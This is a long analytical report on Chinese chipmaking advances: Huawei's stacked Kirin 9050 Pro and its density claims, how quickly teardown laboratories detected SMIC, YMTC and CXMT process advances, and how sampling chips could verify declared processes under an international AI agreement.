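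Huawei reported large power savings over the Kirin 9030 Pro at equal performance: 66 percent for the AI unit, 58 percent for graphics and 41 percent for the main CPU core. Shorter wires account for only part of the savings. Folding also made room for more circuits, which can do the same work more slowly and at a lower voltage. According to Huawei, the AI unit went from one large and two small cores to four large ones, and its supply voltage fell from 0.85 to 0.55 volts. Because switching energy depends on the square of the voltage, the lower voltage alone saves about 58 percent of the energy per switch. Huawei also reported that the AI unit is 141 percent faster than its predecessor at full speed, but then produces more heat per square millimetre.

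Stacking was not new. Hutcheson (2026) wrote in *Huawei's Strategic Assault on Moore's Law*, for TechInsights, that there was "little new here". Caixin's *Huawei's Bid to Rewrite the Rules of Chip Scaling* (2026) compared LogicFolding to a stacking technology that TSMC proposed in 2018 and has mass-produced since 2022. AMD already sells processors with extra cache on a second die. Huawei's design is more ambitious because it divides single blocks of logic between the layers, which is harder than stacking whole blocks.

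### Two ways of counting density

Huawei claimed that folding raised transistor density from 155 to 238 million per square millimetre. Neither number is comparable with the densities that outside laboratories publish.

One is the formula. He calculated density as 2 divided by the product of gate pitch and cell height. For SMIC's cells, the two terms of the usual formula come to:

0.6 × (4 ÷ 3) + 0.4 × (32 ÷ 19) ≈ 1.47

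The usual formula uses 1.47 where Huawei uses 2, so Huawei's method gives a density 35.7 percent higher for the same chip. Wu Zihao, a semiconductor consultant quoted by Caixin, corrected for this difference and got 175 million transistors per square millimetre instead of 238 million. The same correction lowers the older chip's density from 155 million to 114 million, almost exactly what Ahmad and Wagner measured for N+3.

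Huawei's figure of 155 million implies that gate pitch times cell height is about 12,900 square nanometres. The measured dimensions give 12,996, a difference of less than 1 percent. Huawei had therefore provided a check on the measurements three weeks before SemiAnalysis published them. Anyone who knew the formula could have calculated N+3's density from the May paper without taking a phone apart.

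The other reason is that the corrected figure of 175 million counts the transistors in both stacked layers but divides by the area of only one. Dividing by the area of both gives an average of 88 million per layer, less than the 113 million that N+3 reaches in a single-layer chip. Stacking fits more transistors into the same package area without making them smaller, and the phone maker has to pay for twice as much silicon.

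Ahmad and Wagner applied the per-package method to AMD's MI450X, a stacked AI chip that combines two TSMC processes, and calculated a density of 460 million transistors per square millimetre in 2026. Huawei's roadmap reaches 295 million in 2031. By this measure, the stacked chips of TSMC's customers are already well ahead of Huawei's 2031 target. The claim of a "1.4 nm equivalent" compares Huawei's stacked chips with single layers of other companies' chips.

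### Inside the Kirin 9050 Pro

The first folded processor, the Kirin 9050 Pro, appeared on 7 September 2026 in the Mate XT 2, a tri-fold phone. TechNode (2026) noted that Huawei had not introduced a new Kirin chip at a flagship launch for six years.

Kurnal Insights, a small analysis firm known for its die photographs, published the first images of the chip's interior on 30 September. According to IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026), they show two dies, each 11.13 × 10.84 mm, or about 120.65 square millimetres. Both the matching sizes and the area fit Huawei's description. Bonding whole wafers requires dies of the same size, and a die this large with one connection every 1.5 micrometres in both directions would have about 54 million connections, close to the 50 million Huawei announced.

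Geekerwan, a Chinese video channel, had a laboratory slice the chip open. Bùi, in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*, reported the results on 3 October:

- SMIC made the upper die, which does most of the computing, on N+3.
- It made the lower die, with the cache and the input and output circuits, on the older N+2.
- About 80,000 vertical connections run through the lower die to the package, and the space they need takes up about 8 percent of its usable area.
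- The major blocks span both dies. In the largest CPU core, for example, most of the calculating circuits sit above and the caches directly below.

The last finding supports Huawei's claim that it folded individual blocks. But a core with its cache underneath is closer to AMD's design than to logic split evenly between two layers. Downing (2026), in *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei's LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*, described the lower die as mostly cache and input/output circuits, and asked how much logic Huawei had stacked. If Huawei stacked little logic, a density formula based on logic cells is a poor description of the lower die.

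The evidence for the two processes is weaker than it was for the Kirin 9030. Neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed them. The findings public in early October came from a video channel and die photographs, and included no published pitches. IT之家 attributed the same split between N+3 and N+2 to an X user who had studied the photographs. A laboratory could determine which process made each die by measuring its cell height, since 228 and 252 nm are easy to tell apart.

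The split is economically plausible, because memory and input/output circuits gain less from a finer process than logic does, and N+2 avoids the quadruple patterning that N+3 needs for its smallest wires. The split also means that the most advanced Huawei phone of 2026 used no SMIC process newer than the previous year's, although its processor was much faster. Speed tests are even weaker evidence of manufacturing progress for stacked chips than for flat ones.

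The yield is also uncertain. When a factory bonds whole wafers, it cannot choose which dies to pair, and a defect in either die can ruin both. At 0.24 defects per square centimetre, the density implied by Gregory Allen's 2025 estimate for AI chips, 75 percent of single dies this size would work but only 56 percent of pairs. An unstacked chip as large as the Kirin 9030 would yield 71 percent at the same density. Caixin nevertheless reported that He said the new chip's yield was already slightly better than its predecessor's. If so, SMIC had reduced its defects considerably, or Huawei had built in spare circuits to replace faulty ones.

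Huawei's product range could reflect either a supply problem or ordinary marketing. In the Mate 90 series, launched on 1 October, only the two most expensive models have the Kirin 9050 Pro. The standard Mate 90 uses the Kirin 9030, which suggests that SMIC could by then make N+3 chips for more than a single premium model.

Huawei also advertised the chip's origin, a claim Amir (2026) reported on 15 September in *Huawei says its new smartphone chip is entirely free of any US-made components*. A teardown can test this claim only part by part, and it can't show where the machines that made the parts came from. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro (Huawei Mate 80 Series) Advanced Packaging* (2026) described the previous year's device as fully manufactured in China. Ahmad and Wagner found that the same package contained South Korean memory from Samsung in some phones and memory from the Chinese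 firm CXMT in others.

### Who can still open the chips

In October 2025 China put TechInsights on its "unreliable entity" list, according to Particle.news' *TechInsights Ties Huawei’s Kirin 9030 to SMIC’s N+3 Process*. Under the list's 2020 rules, the government can bar a listed company from trading with or investing in China, and can bar its staff from entering the country. Bloomberg reported the same month that TechInsights had found TSMC dies in Huawei's Ascend 910C, and the timing suggests a connection but does not establish one.

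The listing did not stop TechInsights from getting a Mate 80, and the company identified N+3 about two months later. It then published at least five further analyses of the phone or its processor. A popular phone is hard to keep from a laboratory, because any traveller or reseller can take one abroad. But few customers have Huawei's AI chips, and they now have one more reason to refuse a company that the government has publicly named. The listing will therefore probably most affect access to the chips that were already hardest to obtain, which also limits what a formal test based on purchased samples could cover.

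The second uncertainty about TechInsights is its ownership. Ahmad and Wagner wrote in June 2026 that its private-equity owners were selling the company, which they said had faced almost no credible competition for decades and had underinvested in equipment. Tom's Hardware named Oakley Capital and CVC Growth among the investors and noted that nobody had officially confirmed a sale. The criticism is a competitor's view, since it appeared in the article that introduced SemiAnalysis' own laboratory and invited readers to commission teardowns. The series of Kirin 9030 reports does not suggest a laboratory in decline, but it provides little evidence about the age of the microscopes.

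SemiAnalysis had spent a year and a half building its laboratory in Oregon, and the Kirin 9030 teardown was its first public report. Public evidence that SMIC made the Kirin 9000S had depended heavily on TechInsights. SemiAnalysis provided a second source for N+3 by cutting open its own samples and publishing the dimensions, which TechInsights had reserved for subscribers. Outsiders could then check the calculations and compare them with Huawei's figures.

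SemiAnalysis's laboratory does not fully replace TechInsights'. It is still building a similar collection of reference chips, and it had to rely on Kurnal's die photographs for the Kirin 9020. SemiAnalysis also plans to concentrate on data-centre chips for its main clients, so free reports on Chinese phone processors will depend on its commercial priorities. Kurnal and Geekerwan add more early evidence, but they do not add more measurements.

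### SMIC's processes at other factories

Until 2026, a Chinese 7 nm-class chip could in practice be attributed to SMIC, but that may be changing. Ahmad and Wagner wrote that SMIC was licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong, another large Chinese foundry group, and Hua Hong's affiliate HLMC, at the government's direction rather than by choice. They gave no source, date, factory or volume, so the claim still needs confirmation.

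To make chips under a licence, Hua Hong would also need the right lithography, etching and inspection machines, and engineers who could bring the process to a usable yield. In 2024, SMIC was short of American machines, not knowledge. Licensing could raise China's total output if Hua Hong has suitable machines that SMIC cannot use, but it might mostly move production from one company to the other if they compete for the same scarce equipment.

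Ahmad and Wagner expected export controls aimed at SMIC to become less effective once other factories knew how to run its processes. They named Alibaba's chip business and the AI-chip designer Cambricon as possible beneficiaries. Estimates of SMIC's capacity would also no longer cover all of China's capacity for 7 nm-class chips.

A laboratory might struggle to distinguish a Hua Hong chip made on a licensed N+3 process from one made by SMIC, because the two would have nearly the same gate pitch, cell height and wiring. Analysts would have to rely on factory-specific traces on the die, and they would need a chip known to come from Hua Hong for comparison.

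## How long each advance went undetected and what could be made meanwhile

TechInsights published its identification of the Kirin 9000S six days after the Mate 60 Pro went on sale. Measured from the sale, the detection lag was very short. Measured from the start of risk production, it was probably more than a year and may have been 29 months. The full lag has four stages:

1. Risk production to first shipment. The foundry improves the process while its customer prepares a product, and outsiders have nothing to buy.
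2. First shipment to a sample in the laboratory. Outsiders can buy the product, but someone has to think it is worth cutting open.
3. Sample to first finding. The laboratory measures enough to name the process class and usually the manufacturer.
4. First finding to full report. The laboratory completes its study of the chip's structures and materials.

The table gives the dates for SMIC's three processes. Documented dates come from the company or laboratory itself, reported dates from a seller, a leaked letter or the press, and inferred dates from other evidence.

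| Event | N+1 | N+2 | N+3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk production | December 2020 (reported), by March 2021 (documented) | April 2021 (reported, as a forecast; inferred to mean N+2) | November 2023 to November 2024 (inferred) |
| First product offered | April to September 2021 (reported) | 29 August 2023 (documented) | 25 November 2025 (documented) |
| Sample in the laboratory | April 2021 to July 2022 (inferred) | by 3 September 2023 (inferred) | by early December 2025 (inferred) |
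| First finding | 19 July 2022 (documented) | 4 September 2023 (documented) | 11 December 2025 (documented) |
| Full report for subscribers | by September 2022 (inferred) | September 2023 (inferred) | 13 March 2026 (documented) |

The risk-production date for N+3 is the weakest entry because it is based only on counting back the 12 to 24 months that TrendForce considers typical for an advanced process.

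### Where the time went

For N+1, most of the delay came after the product was on the market. Bloomberg's *China's Top Chipmaker Makes Big Tech Advances Despite US Curbs* (2022) dates TechInsights' announcement to 19 July 2022. The announcement came 470 days after the American firm Compute North advertised the mining machine, 300 days after the maker, MinerVa, put it on its website, and about a year after July 2021, when MinerVa said mass production had begun.

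MinerVa's website advertised a 7 nm chip but did not name the manufacturer, according to Bloomberg, and Asia Times quoted MinerVa's description of the process as "mature foundry technology". Someone who saw only the website would have had little reason to buy the machine. Compute North's notice, however, named SMIC, so Asia Times argued that people had known for more than a year that SMIC had crossed the line the US government had drawn. That overstates what a reseller's claim about an unfamiliar company's chip could establish, but the claim was specific, and a laboratory could have checked it for the price of one machine.

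It is unclear when TechInsights got its sample. In its first notice, the company promised more details from planned analyses, which suggests the work had only recently begun. A day later, SemiAnalysis listed three detailed reports on the chip by title, though some may still have been in preparation. The first analysis of the Kirin 9000S took about a day, so even a much slower analysis of the mining chip would explain only a few weeks of the delay.

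Almost all of the delay in detecting N+2 came before a product made with it went on sale. If SMIC began risk production in April 2021, as the letter under Liang Mong Song's name forecast, no known N+2 product was on the market for 28 of the 29 months before the identification. This is the longest interval in the table, but its starting point is doubtful because SMIC never confirmed that it met this date or that the "7nm" in the translation Zafar published was N+2.

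The 28 months are slightly longer than the usual 12 to 24. If N+2 took a typical time, risk production began between August 2021 and August 2022, and the whole lag was 12 to 24 months. SMIC may have started late, started on time but struggled with yield, or made N+2 chips for a product that no laboratory took apart. The public evidence does not show which of these happened.

N+3 resembles N+2. TechInsights identified it 16 days after Huawei launched the phone, following what was probably a year or more of risk production.

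The time from first finding to full report matters less for early warning, since the main conclusion is already public by then. TechInsights probably finished its main N+2 report within a month, while its full N+3 study came three months after the announcement. Readers without a subscription waited much longer for measurements. SemiAnalysis' June 2026 teardown made most of N+2's dimensions public 33 months after the process was identified, and N+3's after six months.

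### When production for the phone must have begun

The April 2021 date is uncertain, but the phone's sale date sets a limit on how late SMIC could have started. A wafer spends months in the factory because it goes through the same kinds of machine dozens of times. The following times are rules of thumb for an advanced process, not figures from SMIC or Huawei:

| Step | Assumption | Days |
|---|---|---|
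| Processing the wafer | 87 masks (WikiChip's estimate for TSMC's N7), at 1 to 1.5 days each | 87–131 |
| Cutting, packaging and testing the chips | 3 to 6 weeks | 21–42 |
| Assembling the phones and getting them to shops | 2 to 4 weeks | 14–28 |
| Total | | 122–201 |

Counting back from 29 August 2023 gives a wafer start date of 29 April with the shortest production times and 9 February with the longest. SMIC must therefore have started the wafers for the first phones by the end of April, and probably some weeks earlier. Reuters' forecast of a Huawei 5G phone with an SMIC chip appeared on 12 July, when the processors for the first phones were almost certainly finished or close to it.

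Test chips must have existed even earlier. Benchmark results for a Huawei device, probably the Mate 60 Pro, appeared online on 30 March 2023. Allowing only for processing and packaging, SMIC would have started those wafers between early October and mid-December 2022. Foundries can rush a few wafers past the queues, but even if SMIC halved the processing time, it must have started them by late January 2023. If the device was the Mate 60 Pro, SMIC was running Huawei's design on N+2 at least seven months before outsiders could buy the chip.

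The same calculation gives a latest start date between 8 May and 26 July 2025 for the wafers used in the first N+3 phones. N+3 wafers probably take longer to make than the calculation assumes, because some wires need quadruple patterning. So SMIC had probably already begun making N+3 processors when TechInsights identified the Kirin X90 as an N+2 chip on 23 June 2025.

The calculation also somewhat supports Compute North's early date for the mining machine. Liang had said that N+1 needed about ten fewer masks than a normal 7 nm process. With 77 masks, a chip ready on 5 April 2021 would have entered the factory between late October and late December 2020. In early December SMIC had hinted to an investor that trial production was under way, so the first machines could have contained chips from those trials. If MinerVa's July 2021 date instead refers to the first wafers, chips from that run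 would not have been ready until October, after the product had appeared on the website.

### Two memory makers

The three SMIC cases suggest that laboratories identify phone chips quickly and obscure chips slowly. Two Chinese memory makers provide a further test.

YMTC, based in Wuhan, makes flash memory, which stores data in phones and solid-state drives. Manufacturers fit more data on a chip by stacking more layers of memory cells, so the layer count is a rough measure of progress. In late November 2022, TechInsights' *YMTC's Xtacking 3.0, first to 200+ layers* (2022) announced the discovery of YMTC's 232-layer memory in the HikSemi CC700 drive. It was the first flash memory with more than 200 layers that TechInsights had found on the market, ahead of products from Samsung, Micron and SK Hynix.

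HikSemi launched the drive in the fourth quarter of 2022, according to TechInsights' *YMTC 232L TLC 3D NAND Flash Transistor Characteristics Report*, so the identification took less than two months. Earlier in November, TechInsights had mistakenly identified the same memory in another drive, the TiPlus7100. A laboratory racing to be first can make such mistakes, which is one reason to wait for the full report before relying on a finding.

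A second YMTC chip followed in 2023. It also had 232 layers but stored four bits in each cell, and it held more data per square millimetre than any other flash memory on sale. TechInsights found it in a drive that had gone on sale that July "without much fanfare" (*China Does It Again*, 2023). TechInsights published the finding the same year, so the delay was under six months.

CXMT makes DRAM, the working memory of computers. The South China Morning Post reported that by late 2024, Gloway and KingBank, two brands of the Chinese module maker Powev, were selling modules with Chinese-made chips of DDR5, the latest generation of DRAM. Their sellers described the chips as "domestic". Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT begins producing DDR5 memory* cited a Korean report that CXMT made the chips on its G3 process, which has 17.5 nm lines, but noted that TechInsights seemed to expect the newer G4 process.

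TechInsights bought a Gloway memory kit and found that its chips were made with CXMT's G4 process. TechInsights' *China Enters 2025 with Big Memory Breakthroughs* (2025) described this as the first time the process had appeared on the market, and put CXMT three years behind the three largest DRAM makers. Li's *CXMT advances to 16nm DRAM production, pushes 15nm development* reported that the kit contained 16 chips, each storing 16 gigabits on 66.99 square millimetres. The process had gone undetected for between a few weeks and four months. Outsiders had underestimated CXMT in the same months that rumours about Huawei's "5 nm" phone chip exaggerated SMIC's progress.

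| Case | First offered | First finding | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC N+1, mining chip | April to September 2021 | 19 July 2022 | 10–15 months |
| YMTC, 232 layers | fourth quarter of 2022 | late November 2022 | under 2 months |
| YMTC, 232 layers, four bits per cell | July 2023 | later in 2023 | under 6 months |
| SMIC N+2, Kirin 9000S | 29 August 2023 | 4 September 2023 | 6 days |
| CXMT G4 | late 2024 | early 2025 | weeks to 4 months |
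| SMIC N+3, Kirin 9030 | 25 November 2025 | 11 December 2025 | 16 days |
| Stacked Kirin 9050 Pro | 7 September 2026 | 3 October 2026 | 26 days |

The pattern holds, though the phones and the mining chip are the extremes of a range. The Kirin 9050 Pro result deserves less weight than the other phone findings because, although Bùi reported which SMIC processes made its two dies, no pitch measurements from the teardown had been published.

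The best explanation for the differences in detection time is how closely laboratories were watching each maker. TechInsights had said what it would look for in the Mate 60 Pro before it examined the phone, and analysts had argued for months about the process in the Kirin 9030. By contrast, nobody was waiting for MinerVa's next product. Laboratories that follow a maker closely can quickly detect even an advance they did not expect. Yole Group's *YMTC 232-layer 3D NAND memory* called the chip an "unexpected technological breakthrough", yet TechInsights had found it within weeks, presumably because the firm was already following YMTC's drives.

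Chips that are harder to buy also take longer to identify, which helps explain the delay with Huawei's Ascend 910B. It was in data centres for at least 14 months before a laboratory established that TSMC had made it. Inattention also contributed, since most people assumed they already knew the manufacturer. Difficulty of purchase does not explain the delay with the mining chip, which TechInsights bought on the open market.

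Seven cases are too few to establish a firm rule, and the sample is biased because the table can only include chips that a laboratory eventually opened. If SMIC had made an N+1 chip for an industrial customer that never resold it, the detection delay would still be growing, but the chip would be missing from the table. The typical delay for all advanced Chinese chips could therefore be longer than the typical delay in the table.

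### An advance without a product

When the advance is a machine, analysts usually have no product on sale to tear down. In December 2025, Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* revealed that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV lithography machine. The team had finished it early that year, so it had existed for most of a year before the public heard of it. The machine produced EUV light but had not made a working chip.

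Reuters learned of the prototype from two people with knowledge of the project. The team included former ASML engineers, some of whom worked under false names with matching identity cards. A laboratory in Ottawa could not have discovered the prototype, because there was no product for it to buy and examine.

Some public information suggested that China was working on EUV lithography. A team under Lin Nan, formerly ASML's head of light-source technology, had filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. In March 2025 a state optics institute advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers with doctorates. The patents and the advertisement were good evidence of a serious research programme, but they did not show that a complete machine existed.

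Product teardowns will probably not help track China's progress on EUV lithography for years. The government's target for working chips from its prototype is 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. Commercial products would come later still. ASML built its first EUV prototype in 2001 and did not get to commercial chips until 2019, though China has the advantage of knowing that the technology works. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, August 2026) still described a prototype that had made no chips.

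Even a finished chip would be indirect evidence because, as Abt noted, analysts cannot identify the tools that made a chip by examining it. A laboratory could look for wires that are much closer together than the 76 nm pitch that one DUV exposure can print and that lack the traces multi-patterning usually leaves. Such wires would suggest EUV, but they would not show whether the machine was Chinese or Dutch.

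In June 2026, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told ASML that Washington believed one of the company's EUV machines could be operating in China, according to *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026). ASML replied that it had never shipped one there, and that a machine weighing about 180 tonnes and needing constant servicing could hardly be moved or run without its knowledge. The US government has not published any evidence. Outsiders could settle a dispute over the Kirin 9000S by buying one phone, but they have no comparable way to check whether an EUV machine is operating in China.

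Chinese DUV machines pose a similar problem. In July 2026, a source told Reuters that Aishengna, a state-owned company, had begun mass-producing immersion DUV machines (Potkin, *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says*). Aishengna had existed since August 2023 but had no website and had disclosed nothing about its operations. It reportedly planned about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. If SMIC used one of them for N+2, the resulting chip could look much the same as one made with an ASML machine.

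Without a chip to measure, outsiders can recognise a secret machine too late, but they can also credit one years too early, because developers announce equipment long before it is useful. In October 2026, a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, presented a prototype EUV light source and promised to commercialise it within three to five years. Its reported performance was far below what a factory needs (Jo, 2026, *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*). Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, recalled similar excitement a few years earlier over a Chinese DUV machine that, as far as Ahn knew, had never gone into mass production.

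### What accumulates during a lag

A delay matters mostly because of what a factory can make before anyone notices. The number of whole chips that fit on a round wafer is approximately the wafer's area divided by the chip's area, minus a correction for incomplete chips at the edge. For a 300 mm wafer and a chip of area A in square millimetres:

chips per wafer ≈ 70,686 ÷ A − 942 ÷ √(2A)

This gives 596 chips the size of the Kirin 9000S (107 mm²) and 80 the size of a large AI chip (665 mm²). Suppose a factory processes 5,000 wafers a month and half the phone chips work. In a year it makes:

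5,000 × 12 × 596 × 0.5 ≈ 17.9 million phone chips

The wafer output and yields here are illustrative, not estimates of SMIC's actual figures. The table applies the same monthly output to delays of different lengths.

| Length of delay | Phone chips, 50% yield | AI chips, 1% yield | AI chips, 20% yield | AI chips, 40% yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 days (as for N+2, from sale) | 290,000 | 800 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
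| 16 days (as for N+3, from launch) | 780,000 | 2,100 | 42,000 | 84,000 |
| 12 months | 17.9 million | 48,000 | 960,000 | 1.9 million |
| 28 months | 41.7 million | 112,000 | 2.2 million | 4.5 million |

The 1 percent column corresponds to a 50 percent yield on phone chips, because larger chips are more likely to contain defects. A factory that has only just become good enough to make phone chips could therefore run undetected for a year and produce very few large AI chips.

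The assumed 5,000 wafers a month is modest for an established process, less than half of what CSIS's Gregory Allen estimated for SMIC's 7 nm production in autumn 2023. But it is far too high for most of risk production, so the 28-month row is not an estimate of how many N+2 chips SMIC had made before the Mate 60 Pro appeared.

A gradual start would greatly reduce the number of chips made. If output rose steadily from zero to 5,000 wafers a month over a year, while the yield rose from 10 to 50 percent, the factory would make about 6.6 million phone chips instead of 17.9 million. About 84 percent of them would come in the second half of the year, so finding the process a few months earlier would make the number produced before detection much smaller.

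Faster laboratory work would help very little with phones. At full output, cutting the laboratory time for N+2 from six days to one would reduce undetected production by about 250,000 chips. Far more production starts before the first sale. If a foundry starts 5,000 wafers a month throughout the 122 to 201 days it takes to get a phone into shops, it will have started wafers for 6 to 10 million working processors by the time a laboratory can buy the phone.

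For AI chips, the time after first shipment is the larger problem. During a 14-month delay like the one for the Ascend 910B, a factory with a 20 percent yield could make about 1.1 million large dies. If Huawei put two in each product and lost a quarter of the products in packaging, that would be enough for 420,000 finished AI chips, not far below the 507,000 SemiAnalysis estimated Huawei shipped in 2024.

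## Testing a declared process by analysing chips

An international agreement on AI could require every state to declare the most advanced chip process its factories can run. The process largely determines how many transistors a factory gets from each wafer, so the declaration would help other states judge how fast a country could build up AI hardware if it broke the agreement. Those states might be able to check the declaration by collecting the country's chips, measuring them as in the SMIC teardowns, and comparing the results with what the country declared.

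### What published proposals ask of chip plants

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, adapted methods from nuclear inspections to chip plants. To catch a plant that under-reports its output, inspectors would fit instruments to the chipmaking machines, track purchases of materials and watch what leaves the site. They would also search for undeclared machines and compare the building with its plans to find secret rooms. To detect secret plants, they would use satellites, suppliers' sales records and short-notice inspections. Baker offered the scheme as evidence that verification could mostly use methods states had already accepted, not as a recommendation.

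*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) proposes that inspectors infer a plant's capability from its equipment. If they found an EUV machine, they could fairly easily tell what kind of chips the plant could make, and the floor area and number of lithography machines would limit how many. The absence of EUV machines is much less informative. Inspectors at SMIC's advanced factories in 2022 would have found none, and the DUV machines there could have been printing either 14 nm or 7 nm-class chips.

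*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that inspectors use cameras, stock checks and employee interviews to confirm a plant's claimed capacity and look for unauthorised production. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty. The treaty covers AI-chip production from making logic and memory chips to final assembly, and would halt production at any plant that cannot feasibly be monitored. It leaves the monitoring methods to an annex. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists similar measures, along with surveillance for new plants and verified shutdown of existing ones.

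Some of these proposals involve examining chips. Wasil and colleagues suggest inspecting a sample, possibly midway through production, and Scher and Thiergart suggest testing finished chips. Both want to confirm that the chips contain the governance mechanisms the agreement requires, such as circuits that report a chip's location. Baker would check random samples for tampering. None of these measures uses a chip's dimensions to determine which process made it.

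Determining a chip's process in the laboratory is probably easier than confirming that the chip contains the right circuits. A process test needs only the spacing of repeated features, which laboratories have measured in every SMIC generation so far. To confirm the circuits, analysts have to recognise individual cells. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) examined four cell libraries and found that each contained pairs of cells that had different functions but looked almost identical in images. The problem grew as features shrank, most sharply between the 40 nm and 28 nm designs.

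### A workable test

The declaration should list dimensions, because a node name is too vague to test. A state that declared "7 nm" could claim that any chip from N+1 to N+3 matched it. Useful dimensions would be the gate pitch, standard-cell height, smallest metal pitch and area of the densest SRAM bitcell, for each process at each factory.

The agreement also has to define when a process exists. SMIC's annual report and the letter under Liang Mong Song's name differed on whether N+1 was in risk production or mass production. Counting wafers would avoid such disputes. For example, the agreement could require a state to declare a process once a factory had started 100 wafers on it, whatever the company called that stage.

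Each state would then deposit pieces of wafer from every declared process in storage that both sides seal. A laboratory could use these reference samples to recognise each factory's chips. This requirement would also expose a state that exaggerated its capability, since it would have trouble supplying a sample from a process it could not run. If several factories shared a licensed process, each would have to provide its own sample.

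Inspectors could buy phones and computers anonymously in shops, as TechInsights does, but they would need access to data centres to get AI chips. Scher and colleagues would require states to register all but the smallest clusters of AI chips, with serial numbers where available, and inspectors could pick serial numbers at random from such a register. Because cutting a chip open destroys it, *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) suggests a "cut-and-choose" protocol, in which the owner presents a batch, the inspector chooses at random which chips to destroy, and the rest go into use. The owner does not know which chips the inspector will pick, so cannot prepare a few acceptable ones for inspection.

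Broken or surplus chips would be a cheaper source. The draft treaty already requires that these be destroyed under supervision, so a laboratory could get some for almost nothing. But they would tend to be old, and so unlikely to come from a new process.

Two laboratories, one chosen by each side, would measure every chip. A die is large enough for both to cut their own slices and still leave a piece that can be sealed in case of a dispute. China has put TechInsights on its "unreliable entity" list, so the parties would probably have to set up or accredit new laboratories. To find out how often each laboratory makes mistakes, the organisers could include reference chips in the deliveries without telling the laboratories.

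Finally, the parties have to agree in advance how large a difference counts as a discrepancy. The IAEA, the international agency that inspects civil nuclear facilities, faces the same problem when it compares the amount of material an operator declares with the amount its inspectors measure. It tests statistically whether measurement error could explain the difference, and investigates further if it couldn't.

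For chips, a sensible quantity to compare is the gate pitch multiplied by the cell height, since this largely determines logic density. Suppose a laboratory's typical error (one standard deviation) is 1 percent for each dimension and the two errors are independent. The error in the product is then:

√(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.4 percent

A limit of three standard deviations would be about 4.2 percent. Random error would still make roughly one conforming chip in 740 appear finer than the limit allows, so a laboratory testing 150 chips would have an 18 percent chance of at least one false alarm. Requiring both laboratories to find the discrepancy in the same chip would reduce that chance to about 0.03 percent, provided their errors are independent. An error in a microscope's magnification would affect both dimensions in the same direction, but measuring a reference sample in the same session would cancel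 most of it.

With this limit, the test would clearly catch an SMIC N+3 chip declared as N+2, because the product is 18 percent smaller for N+3 than for N+2. But an N+2 chip could have passed as N+1, because N+2 was only about 4 percent denser. That might be acceptable if the agreement is about transistors per wafer. If it is about speed, the laboratories would also have to probe individual transistors, as TechInsights did for the Kirin 9000S, and the test would take longer.

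The limit should apply only to chips that are finer than declared, because a coarser chip is not evidence of a false declaration. Factories keep making older products, and laboratories sometimes cut through a sparsely wired part of a chip. Laboratories would have to measure each die in a stacked processor separately, since Huawei's density figure for its folded chip adds two layers together.

### One chip can disprove a declaration, but no number can prove it

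If a state has declared N+2 as its best process and both laboratories find a chip with the dimensions of N+3, the declaration is wrong or out of date. This conclusion requires evidence that the chip came from one of the state's own factories and of when it was made. Huawei's 2023 laptop contained a TSMC chip from 2020, and someone who looked only at its dimensions could have concluded that China had a 5 nm process. The test would therefore need reference samples from every country with an advanced foundry, including countries that nobody suspects.

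If the chip was made before the declaration, the state probably gave false information, but if it was made after, the state may only have failed to report a new process in time. Package markings are weak evidence of when a chip was made, as the 2020 date code on the Kirin 9000S showed. Production records would be better evidence, as would a component that did not exist before a certain year.

Conforming chips are much weaker evidence. Plant-health inspectors have the same difficulty when they check shipments for pests. Guidance published by NAPPO, the North American plant protection organisation, states that sampling can never prove a pest is absent. It can only show, with a known level of confidence, that infestation is below some level. For randomly chosen chips, the chance of finding at least one from an undeclared process is:

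probability = 1 − (1 − share of undeclared chips)^(number of chips tested)

If 2 percent of the accessible chips come from an undeclared process, each random pick has a 98 percent chance of missing them. The chance that 150 picks all miss them is 0.98^150, or about 5 percent, so the test would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

| Undeclared share of accessible chips | Chips needed for a 95% chance of finding one | Chance with 150 chips |
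|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | over 99.9% |
| 2% | 149 | 95% |
| 1% | 299 | 78% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 14% |
| 0 | no number is enough | 0 |

The size of the total stock hardly matters. The IAEA uses a formula for finite stocks:

number to test = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

N is the number of items, D is the number of false ones among them, and β is the accepted chance of missing all the false ones. With β at 5 percent, inspectors have to test 149 chips if 200 in a stock of 10,000 are undeclared, and 140 if 20 in a stock of 1,000 are undeclared.

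A sample of 150 chips is affordable. The phones would cost $150,000 at roughly $1,000 each, and AI chips would cost $3 million at $20,000 each. A laboratory with three microscopes would need 50 working days at about one chip per microscope per day. It could save time by photographing all the dies first and slicing only a few of each design, because a layout drawn for one process will not normally work on another.

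Even if inspectors found no undeclared chips in a sample, many could still exist. Two percent of Huawei's roughly 32 million Kirin products a year is 640,000. Real samples are also less informative than the formula implies, because a state can keep undeclared chips away from places where inspectors can get them. If undeclared chips make up 2 percent of all chips but inspectors can reach only a tenth of them, the chance of finding one in a sample of 150 falls from 95 to 26 percent, and it falls to zero if the state keeps all of them in a closed military facility.

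How much a clean sample should reassure other states therefore depends on what they think a cheater would do. Suppose a government thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a hidden process exists. If one does, the government considers it equally likely that the chips it produces make up 2 percent of the accessible supply or that none are accessible. If 150 sampled chips all conform, the government's estimate that a hidden process exists should fall to about 18 percent. Testing thousands more would lower it only slightly, because almost all the remaining suspicion concerns inaccessible chips.

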